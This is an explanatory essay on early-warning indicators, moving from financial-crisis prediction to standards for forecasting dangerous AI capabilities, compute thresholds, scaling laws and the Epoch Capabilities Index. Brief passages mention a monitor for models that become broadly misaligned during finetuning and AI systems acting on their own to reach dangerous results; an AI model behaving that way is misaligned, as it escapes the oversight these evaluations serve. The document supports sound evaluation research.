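In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tried to explain why some of 107 countries suffered more than others. This should have been easier than predicting a crisis, because they already knew that one had occurred and when. They estimated the severity of each country's crisis from the changes in its GDP, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate during 2008. They then looked for links between severity and more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices and foreign reserves.

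Only one indicator, the size of the rise in share prices before the crisis, was a robust predictor. This is more discouraging than a failure on new data would be, because Rose and Spiegel could search for a good fit in-sample and still found almost nothing. They suggested that the causes might differ between countries, or that the crisis was an outside shock that hit countries regardless of their own weaknesses. In either case, national statistics would give a model little useful information. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), they again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses (roughly, those that exported more than they imported) seemed better protected from the slowdown.

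Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They suspected, as many people did, that indicators which work for one round of crises fail in the next. To test this fairly, they took their indicators from a review of more than 80 earlier papers instead of searching for whatever fitted 2008. The two indicators that had done best in the older literature were reserves and a recent rise in the real exchange rate. The level of a country's reserves in 2007 was a consistent, statistically significant predictor of how it fared. A rise in the real exchange rate predicted which currencies would fall, but it predicted other kinds of damage less consistently.

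The two papers may disagree partly because they measured the damage over different periods. Frankel and Saravelos used late 2008 to early 2009, and think this probably explains why their results are stronger than those of Rose and Spiegel, who used annual data. Their window is sensible, since the worst of the panic came in late 2008, but they chose it after the crisis, so their test fixed the indicators in advance but not the outcome measure. At best, low reserves could be used to predict which countries a crisis would hurt, but the test cannot show that they could be used to predict the crisis itself.

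### Booms in credit and asset prices

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on timing. It studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, looking for three-year periods in which credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly, either among businesses (company debt and share prices) or among households (household debt and house prices). After such a period, the probability of a financial crisis within the next three years was 40%, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor asset prices had grown unusually fast.

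Rapid credit growth seems to be a better warning sign of financial crises when combined with soaring prices. Greenwood told Harvard Magazine (2021) that credit growth alone gives only modest forecasting ability. Rapid lending may simply mean that a poor country is acquiring a normal banking system, but when prices are also soaring, it more often means that lenders have become careless.

Greenwood and colleagues knew about the 2008 crisis when they chose this indicator, so their result is not a prospective test. But *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (Borio and Lowe, 2002) had already reported that sustained rapid credit growth together with large increases in asset prices appeared to make financial instability more likely. The years after 2002 were therefore new data for the general idea, though not for the exact thresholds, and the idea held up. The finding does not really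 contradict Rose and Spiegel, because a boom can make a crisis at home more likely while doing little to explain which other countries the crisis spreads to.

A 40% probability also means that most of these warnings are not followed by a crisis within three years. Whether such a warning justifies action depends on how disruptive the action would be. A regulator might reasonably ask banks to hold more capital on those odds, but would be very unlikely to close them.

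### Figures that nobody had at the time

Regulators have applied this research by using the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of credit to GDP minus its long-run trend. Under Basel III, the international rules for banks, the gap is a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. The trend usually comes from a Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a smooth curve to the data. In the middle of the series, the curve depends on the data before and after each date. The latest date has no later data yet, so its trend estimate can change a good deal as new figures arrive.

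Suppose credit is 150% of GDP and the filter puts the trend at 140%, so the gap is 10 points. If credit then collapses in a crisis, the later figures might lower the trend estimate for the original date to 134%, which widens the gap to 16 points. If credit keeps growing instead, the estimate rises and the gap might shrink to 4 points. In both cases the recalculated gap appears to predict the outcome better than the original did, because the calculation now includes data on the outcome. The test of cay as a predictor of share returns had a similar flaw.

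Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the unreliable estimate of the trend at the end of the series, rather than from statistical agencies correcting their credit and GDP figures. Quast also finds the Basel III gaps unreliable, and warns that a regulator who has to keep revising them may struggle to justify having asked banks for more capital.

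These revisions are a serious problem for using the gap to measure excess credit. They are less of a problem for using it as a warning, because a rough estimate made at the time may still tend to be high before crises. Testing this requires using those rough estimates. Borio and Lowe calculated trends using only data up to each date. Alessi and Detken did the same, and also allowed for publication delays of at least one quarter, and a full year for German house prices.

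Even so, Alessi and Detken put "real time" in quotation marks in their title. They had to use the latest corrected data for credit and GDP, and they chose the percentile for each threshold after seeing every boom between 1979 and 2002. They then tested the boom of 2005 to 2007, which they had not used to choose the percentiles. The global private credit gap gave persistent warnings of it. The global money gap, a similar measure based on cash and bank deposits that can be spent at once, gave none, although it had been the best of all 89 indicators for a policymaker who particularly wanted to avoid false alarms.

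## Standards for judging an indicator of dangerous AI capabilities

An AI indicator can fail for the same reasons as the financial ones, and for some that are particular to AI. It deserves trust if:

1. its authors fixed the indicator, target, threshold and lead time before anyone knew the outcome
2. it forecasts better than a naive rule
3. someone has counted both its misses and its false alarms, and stated how uncertain the counts are
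4. its warnings come early enough for people to act
5. its target is the dangerous capability itself, rather than another test that stands in for it
6. it still works on new models, with other developers and better elicitation, and after developers have started training on it.

### Fixed in advance

Suppose researchers test 20 indicators that have nothing to do with the target, and call a result a success if chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. If the indicators are independent, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 20, which brings the probability back to about 5%. But readers rarely know how many indicators a research group tried and dropped. They can be much more confident in a result if the group committed in writing to its choice of indicators before testing them.

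Testing an indicator on new data is fairly easy in AI, because new models appear every few months. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) use these releases to address a problem with researchers who label data with a language model and keep adjusting the instructions until they get the result they want. Under their procedure, researchers publish the whole plan and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tried it on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 a model would wrongly attribute to AI. Of the seven setups that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not produce one on the new model.

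Their template also requires a definition of "eligible" precise enough for a stranger to apply to any new release. An early warning indicator needs the same precision. It meets this standard if a dated, public document lets an outsider decide, for any later model, whether there was a warning and whether the target capability arrived by the deadline. Developers see their models long before the public does, so they must publish their predictions before their internal tests begin.

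An indicator can also pass if its authors published it years ago and someone else now scores it without changing it. Berg and Pattillo came close to this with the currency crisis models, but they had to re-estimate them.

### Better than a naive rule

Because most AI scores rise together, the obvious baselines for judging an indicator are assuming that the target's current trend will continue and using a general capability score. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, distinguishes criterion validity (scores vary with some outcome outside the test) from incremental validity (scores add information beyond general capability). If an indicator lacks incremental validity, a company could track the general score instead and save the cost of the special test.

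Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked whether safety tests for AI agents (models that act through tools such as a browser) help predict task success beyond what general knowledge exams predict. They gave up to 22 models the safety tests and two such exams. Exam scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at a separate set of multi-step retail tasks. After controlling for exam scores, the researchers found no detectable link between that success and any of the three safety tests with enough data. However, with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or more, so they may have missed a smaller but still useful contribution.

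A naive rule can also be much cruder than a trend. One of the four safety tests, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable answers had a lower F1, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

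To pass, an indicator must make smaller errors than the naive rule on the same cases, by a margin unlikely to arise by chance. Whoever proposes the indicator should also name the naive rule in advance, because it is easy to find a weak rule to beat once the results are known.

### Counting misses and false alarms

The same four boxes that economists use for currency crises work for AI, but the counts will be small. Suppose ten models have reached a dangerous capability and an indicator gave a warning before every one. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *m*)^10. This falls to 5% when

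m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

so the perfect record is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an indicator that misses one target in four. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a shortcut for this calculation. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, its true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. An indicator would need about 60 targets without a miss to bring the limit down to 5%, and nobody should want to collect that many examples of dangerous models.

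The 26% is an upper limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with whatever else is known. Someone who first treated every miss rate as equally likely would estimate 1/12, or about 8%, after ten successes. A report on an indicator should give both the limit and the estimate.

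False alarms become a problem when the target is rare. Imagine 1,000 releases, of which 5% cross a dangerous line, and a test that is right 90% of the time both for models that cross it and for models that don't:

| | Crosses the line | Does not cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No warning | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 warnings are correct, or 32%. If the test gave false alarms for 1% of the harmless models instead of 10%, about 83% of its warnings would be correct. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, also rises when more models cross the line. If half of all releases crossed it, 90% of the original test's warnings would be correct. Precision measured when few models cross the line is therefore a poor guide to precision when many do, so researchers should report the miss rate and false alarm rate separately.

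All these calculations assume independent cases, and 20 models from a few developers are not 20 independent cases. A developer's models often share training data, methods and even an underlying model, so an indicator that works for one will probably work for the next. Statisticians often adjust for such groups with the formula

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number from each developer, and *r* is the correlation between the results for two models from the same developer. With 20 models, four developers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20/3, or about seven.

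Even that is generous, because it treats different developers as unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three developers' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three forecasts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Neither study tested warning indicators, but both give reason to doubt that each new model is an independent case.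 If the ten successes above came from three developers and counted as only three independent cases, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 63%.

Wang and colleagues nearly drew a false conclusion from a small group of models. Among seven models, those better at recognizing harmless behavior seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when one developer's models were left out at a time. Any study of an indicator can include this simple check.

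People who heed a warning may prevent the event that would have proved it right, so counting false alarms can seem unfair. Testing an indicator against the capability rather than the harm avoids much of this problem, since a company that restricts access to a model can still measure what the model can do. The problem remains if the company stops training, as OpenAI did. Such a case has no outcome yet, so it counts as neither a correct warning nor a false alarm, and developers that kept training can serve as a comparison. This exception should apply only if the company announced the pause when it happened, because otherwise anyone could use it to excuse a false alarm.

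An indicator passes if researchers report all four counts for every model they tested, with uncertainty intervals that account for models sharing a developer. The test also needs enough models that never reached the target, since false alarms can be measured only on those models.

### Time to act

An alarm that gives no advance warning can still look excellent in a table of hits and misses. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes an alarm for models that begin to misbehave broadly during additional training. In the 24 test runs in which both the alarm and the misbehavior occurred, the alarm came before the misbehavior in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero.

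Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured lead time in very small language models. The target was induction, the ability to continue a pattern by copying what came after the same item earlier in the text. The indicator was the formation of an internal component that induction needs, which connects each word to the one before it. Across 30 training runs with different random starting points, the order in which the runs formed this component almost perfectly matched the order in which they developed induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 training steps early, or about 15% of the run. A naive rule based on the model's overall prediction error had the same correlation but a median warning of only 50 steps, so comparing correlations alone would have missed the difference between the two rules.

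How much time is enough depends on the response. The lead time has to cover

the longest gap between tests + the time to confirm a warning + the time to build the safeguard

If a developer tests every three months, takes one month to confirm a result and needs six months to build a safeguard, it needs ten months of warning. An indicator passes if even its shorter lead times exceed ten months. The average lead time is not a good enough standard, because it can exceed ten months even when several warnings came too late.

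The amount of testing also affects how soon anyone notices a danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled this by placing danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. Each test looks for a particular level of danger, and evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate. The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The test sensitivity, *r(y)*, describes how thoroughly evaluators test for danger at level *y*. If the threshold is *y\** and AI systems have actually reached level *y_t*, the probability that evaluators have missed the crossing is

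exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y_t

Suppose the threshold is 5 and AI systems have reached 10. If sensitivity is weak but steady at 0.5, the probability of a miss is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If evaluators have built few tests for the more severe dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the probability rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%. With the same drop in sensitivity and a threshold of 8, it is exp(−0.1 × 2), or about 82%.

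Weak testing also delays detection. When danger rises by one level per period, steady testing at the weak rate detects that danger has crossed the threshold after 1.5 periods on average, if it detects it at all. Testing that is four times as sensitive takes half a period on average. Both detect the danger only after it has crossed the threshold, so to get a warning beforehand, evaluators also need tests below the threshold, which show the trend towards it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe levels. They fear that competition will instead push companies to test less just as their models become more dangerous.

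The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests, and real dangers do not lie on one scale. Still, the model gives a good reason to ask how much testing supports a report that no danger was found.

### The right target

Doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood sugar that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials that wait for those outcomes can take a lot of time and money, so researchers have a strong incentive to measure something that responds sooner.

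Relying on a surrogate measure has sometimes been disastrous. Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A trial then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of two such drugs (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The trial had admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate measure, which was the reduction in irregular beats.

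*Surrogate endpoints in trials* also gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood sugar. Later trials found no reduction in cardiovascular risk and more hospital admissions for heart failure. More generally, trials that rely on surrogates have overstated the benefits of treatment by more than 40%.

Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that changing them would change the risk. A developer could make the same mistake by training a model to do badly on a set of questions about weapons. The score would fall, but the model might still be able to help someone build a weapon.

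Researchers can also go wrong by validating one AI test against another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examined ten categories of harm that several benchmarks are meant to measure. If a label such as "physical harm" means the same thing in every benchmark, scores for that harm from two benchmarks should agree more closely than scores for two different harms from the same benchmark. Only four of the ten categories met this condition, all by small margins. In the other six, a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm the benchmark was supposed to measure.

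The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmarks often fail to predict how useful a system is in practice. It cites a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. It also notes that results depend heavily on the prompt and the examples, so a low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something dangerous.

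An indicator passes if researchers have compared it with the dangerous task itself, or with the closest safe imitation they can build. In biology, the comparison task might be a trial in which novices attempt real laboratory work, and in cybersecurity it might be a full attack on a realistic network. A high correlation with another set of exam questions is not enough, no matter how many models it covers.

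### New models, developers and methods

An indicator can work in several new settings and then fail in another, as happened with Howe's small models. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in writing before applying it to a wider model and then to a different artificial language. Induction arrived within the predicted interval in all ten runs with the wider model and nine of ten with the different language, and there were no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which the precursor was useful for something other than induction, and trained ten models in a way that prevented them from learning induction. The precursor formed anyway, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule, which also required an early change in the model's behavior, gave no false alarms.

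The lead time was not stable either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the gap between the precursor and induction became 2.3 times as long, so a forecast based on a fixed number of steps would have been badly wrong. Howe could train these tiny models dozens of times, which no developer can afford to do with a frontier model. But frontier developers change far more than the learning rate from one model to the next, so they have even less reason to expect a relationship found in earlier models to hold.

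Better elicitation can also make an old threshold too high to warn in time, and training on the indicator can cause false alarms. If people then stop trusting the test, they may ignore a later, correct warning.

To pass, an indicator should work without adjustment for at least one later generation of models and for a developer whose models weren't used to choose it. Researchers should repeat the comparison with the best elicitation methods available and with a private version of the test that developers haven't seen. Because developers keep changing their methods, an indicator that passed may stop working, so it needs to be tested again after any major change in training.

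### Acting before the evidence is in

Few indicators could meet all these standards soon. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that evaluators have no track record of forecasting dangerous capabilities. Evaluators may also see too few generations of models before a dangerous one to build such a record. If the harm could be catastrophic, waiting for proof might mean acting too late.

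Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and to justify them to independent experts. For an existing model, a developer would have to explain why it believes that:

- it has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm
- a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one
- its staff have elicited the model's full ability.

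Warnings about future models need further assumptions. The precursor has to be necessary for the dangerous capability, and it has to appear early enough before it for evaluators to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some assumptions about human misuse, because experts can work out what an attacker would need. They are much more doubtful about assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, which might reach the dangerous result by a route no human would take.

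"Declare and Justify" proposes that AI developers be required to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development halt if they cannot justify them. This would be a very demanding rule, since the paper also argues that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. The requirement to publish is useful even to someone who rejects the halt, because it shows critics exactly what to test. However, a well-argued assumption is still not a measurement, and outside reviewers may share the developer's mistakes.

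In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan proposes a quicker way to gather evidence. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer gives a regulator its test results for a model. The regulator then prepares a wider set of tests of the same kind and describes them to the developer. Without running the tests, the developer must predict whether the model will pass each one, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. A developer that does little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its findings apply to new situations, and the regulator could demand more testing or delay the model's release.

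Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with a naive baseline, which would come from a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. The procedure could produce dozens of predictions from one model in a short time, although they would not be independent. Chan acknowledges that running the wider tests directly might be simpler, and that everyone might be equally bad at predicting the results. A regulator that punished underestimates more severely than overestimates would also encourage developers to exaggerate their models' abilities.

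Prediction evaluations test whether someone can generalize from one set of results to another for a single model, so they don't test whether a warning about next year's models is correct. A developer could bring the method much closer to a prospective test by predicting the results of a model it has not yet trained.

Whether to act on an unproven indicator depends mainly on what a false alarm would cost. If each model that crosses the line will cause $1 billion of damage unless the developer takes a precaution that prevents it, the value of the precaution depends on the probability of a crossing. With the test that was right 90% of the time, that probability is 32% after a warning, so the precaution saves about $320 million on average. Without a warning, the probability is 5/860, or 0.6%, and the precaution saves about $6 million on average.

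| Cost of the precaution | Best policy |
|---|---|
| $3 million | Take it for every model |
| $10 million | Take it only after a warning |
| $500 million | Do not take it on this warning alone |

An indicator that is wrong two times out of three can therefore justify a fairly cheap precaution, such as extra monitoring or a short delay while staff run better tests. If the precaution is cheap enough, the developer doesn't need an indicator at all. A long halt in training costs far more, so it requires better evidence unless the possible damage is much greater. If the possible damage were $100 billion, even the $500 million precaution would be worth taking for every model, with or without a warning.

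This calculation requires knowing how often the test is wrong, which nobody knows for an untested indicator. It also ignores that false alarms make people trust later warnings less. Bova and colleagues describe how people facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then look for evidence to support that decision. This will be easier if the last few warnings really were false.

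## Training compute, general benchmark scores and signs in smaller models

The broadest indicators of AI progress are not specific to any one danger. Lawmakers look at how much compute was used to train a model, researchers combine scores from many tests into a single number, and some search small models for weak signs of abilities that larger ones will have. These measures cost little compared with a laboratory trial or a simulated attack. Some are also available before a model exists, so they could in principle give a long lead time.

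### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A common estimate for that stage is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

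Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26, the same threshold as in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump later revoked. The model in the example would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one.

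Neither figure marks a level at which models are known to become dangerous. The AI Act targets models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. In practice, the threshold directs scrutiny to a few very large models and spares the developers of thousands of smaller ones.

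Compute suits this purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas test scores come afterwards. Compute also has a regular relationship with a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. As models grow and their training data grow with them, the loss follows a smooth curve known as a scaling law:

loss = c × N^(−α) + L₀

Here *c* and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller models, and *L₀* is the error that no model could remove. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, but the amount of compute needed for a particular ability changes over time.

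One reason a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated is that developers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much capability rises with compute alone by using three families of Llama models, each of whose members share a training recipe. It attributes the remaining improvement among leading models to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, although results from the three families ranged from no change to a 50-fold fall. At the central rate, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take only 10^25 about 15 months later. A regulator who kept the threshold at 10^26 would then miss new models that reached the ability with less compute.

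Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, by the formula above. Llama 3 8B, released seven months later, took about a fifth as many. On the research group Epoch AI's general capability index, Llama 3 8B scores 116 and Falcon 180B scores 112. The margins of error overlap, so the safest conclusion is that Llama 3 8B matched a model trained with five times its compute.

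Models can also gain ability after pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning and let them use more computing power per answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning, written reasoning and extra computing per answer, because all three arrived within a few months. California's law counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the computing used to run the model.

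Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a backtest that shows how compute compares with a very simple rival, the calendar. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date and, as Welch and Goyal had done with years of returns, forecast each group using only the earlier ones. They tried to predict the best scores on six benchmarks, either directly or by first predicting a general measure of ability. These are the typical errors, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a benchmark:

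| Route to the forecast | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through ratings by users | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through a combined benchmark score | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The two best forecasts both started from the model's release date, so forecasts from compute did not beat a naive rule that uses only that date. The samples were small, and some test periods lasted only two months.

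Compute did better when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models instead of only the leading ones, with an error of 0.102 compared with 0.146 for the release date. Developers release large and small models in the same month, and compute helps to distinguish them. The evidence supports using a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, at least if regulators update the threshold often, but it gives little reason to use the threshold to forecast when a dangerous ability will arrive.

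### Predicting one score from others

If compute is a poor guide because some developers use it more efficiently than others, researchers can use models' benchmark scores instead. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the results of 77 pretrained models on eight standard benchmarks, which covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among other things. A single weighted combination of the scores, roughly an average of all eight, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three combinations accounted for about 97%.

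These three numbers, *S₁* to *S₃*, describe a model's general abilities. Within a family of models that share a recipe, they rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get for their compute, but Ruan and colleagues assumed that the step from general ability to any other task is the same for all of them:

score on the target task = σ(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)

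where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They could therefore fit *a* and the *b*s to models from many developers at once, instead of the three to five that a single family usually offers.

Ruan and colleagues first ran backtests in which they fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, none trained with more than 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, on which earlier researchers had seen models improve suddenly. The curves predicted where the improvement would come, much more accurately than forecasts from compute did. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models would act as agents, but the evidence for this is thin because they tested these predictions on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 for the other.

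"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance", published in May 2024, included fitted curves and a commitment to check them on later models. By September, 20 new models were available for this prospective test, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the curves. The unchanged curves still gave accurate predictions.

However, the curve works for a new model only after someone has run the standard benchmarks on it, so it gives no lead time. To get an early warning, a laboratory would also have to forecast the general abilities of models that do not exist yet. All 20 models came out before the first reasoning models, so the test did not cover the largest recent change in how developers train models.

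### Dated forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues added the missing step in February 2025. They measured general ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They fitted a straight line to the leading models' ratings over time, extended it, and used an S-shaped curve to convert each predicted rating into a benchmark score. A slightly different method had done better in their backtest, but they chose this one because nearly every leading model had a public rating.

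They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation. For the lower level, they ran 17 models themselves with a few simple tools. For the higher one, they also used the best results that anyone had published. Their forecasts for January 2026 were:

| Benchmark | Task | Simple tools | Best published tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity exercises | 55% | 66% |
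| RE-Bench | Research engineering in machine learning | 0.73, where an expert scores 1 | No forecast |

The forecast of 87% was somewhat too high. *The November Revolution* (2026), an online history of recent AI releases, gives 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025. Anthropic's own figure for the model was 80.9%. When Pimpale and colleagues wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 62.2% with the best public tools. They predicted a rise of about 25 points, and the actual rise was 17 to 19, or slightly more if anyone improved the record in the last few weeks. That is a useful forecast for almost a year ahead, and much better than assuming no change. But the forecast was itself an extrapolation of the trend, so it did not beat the fairer baseline of assuming that the trend would continue.

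The direction of the error is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, since they had fitted them mostly to models from before the reasoning era. One possible explanation is that their curve levels off at 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that some benchmarks contain many faulty questions, which can keep even a perfect model below that level.

The other two forecasts are harder to score, because results on Cybench and RE-Bench depend heavily on the tools and the number of attempts that testers allow. Scoring the "simple tools" column properly would require running the models of January 2026 with the original tools, which is possible because Pimpale and colleagues published their code.

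They also forecast when models would reach certain scores, but these forecasts are very uncertain. Their best guess for expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A developer who needs six months to build a safeguard could not plan around an interval of nearly eight years.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecast for a single benchmark soon stops being useful, because benchmarks tend to reach saturation within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining old and new benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from school examinations, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

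expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. For example, two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, at about 145. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML but 47 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope.

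Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results, so it can compare two models even if they were never run on the same test. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The estimates use no information about dates or compute, so a steady rise over time would come from the test results and not from an assumption built into the method.

Ho and colleagues developed the original version and tested how well its trend would have worked as a forecast. A straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose the worst possible date for a forecast, just before the first reasoning models. The error looks more serious in Epoch AI's later analysis, which uses only models released since 2023. In that analysis, leading models without reasoning improved by about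 6 points a year. That trend would have reached 138 by August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150. A developer who relied on it would have underestimated capabilities by 12 points, or about two years of progress at that rate.

The new trend, based on reasoning models, was a rise of 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted it to data from 1 September 2026 and, for each week until the end of the year, gave a range that should contain the score of the next record-setting model 90% of the time. For 12 November, the trend value was 168.0 and the range was 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174, five points above the previous record and higher than expected from the earlier trend.

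This was close to a prospective test, since Epoch AI had fixed the trend and the range before the model came out. The result fell almost exactly on the upper edge of the range. Even if the trend had not changed, about one new record in 20 would land above the range. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", although they mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress.

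Scores on the index can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but by November the score was 169. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average, and it regularly adds new results. The three-point difference is half the distance between Fable 5.2 and the trend line. A fair test of the index needs the scores that were available at the time, as does a test of the credit gaps that economists use to predict crises.

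To measure how easily ordinary variation can look like a faster trend, Ho and colleagues generated artificial data and raised an alarm whenever the slope seemed to have at least doubled. With moderate noise, the alarm detected a real doubling within two or three months. But when the artificial trend had not changed, it still went off in 38% of cases on average. Applied to the real record up to late 2025, the method gave a 1.95-fold increase in the rate of progress in the spring of 2024, just below the threshold, so it raised no alarm. Epoch AI later concluded from other tests that progress had accelerated. Because the alarm produced so many false positives and missed the one known case, it is useful for little more than prompting a closer look.

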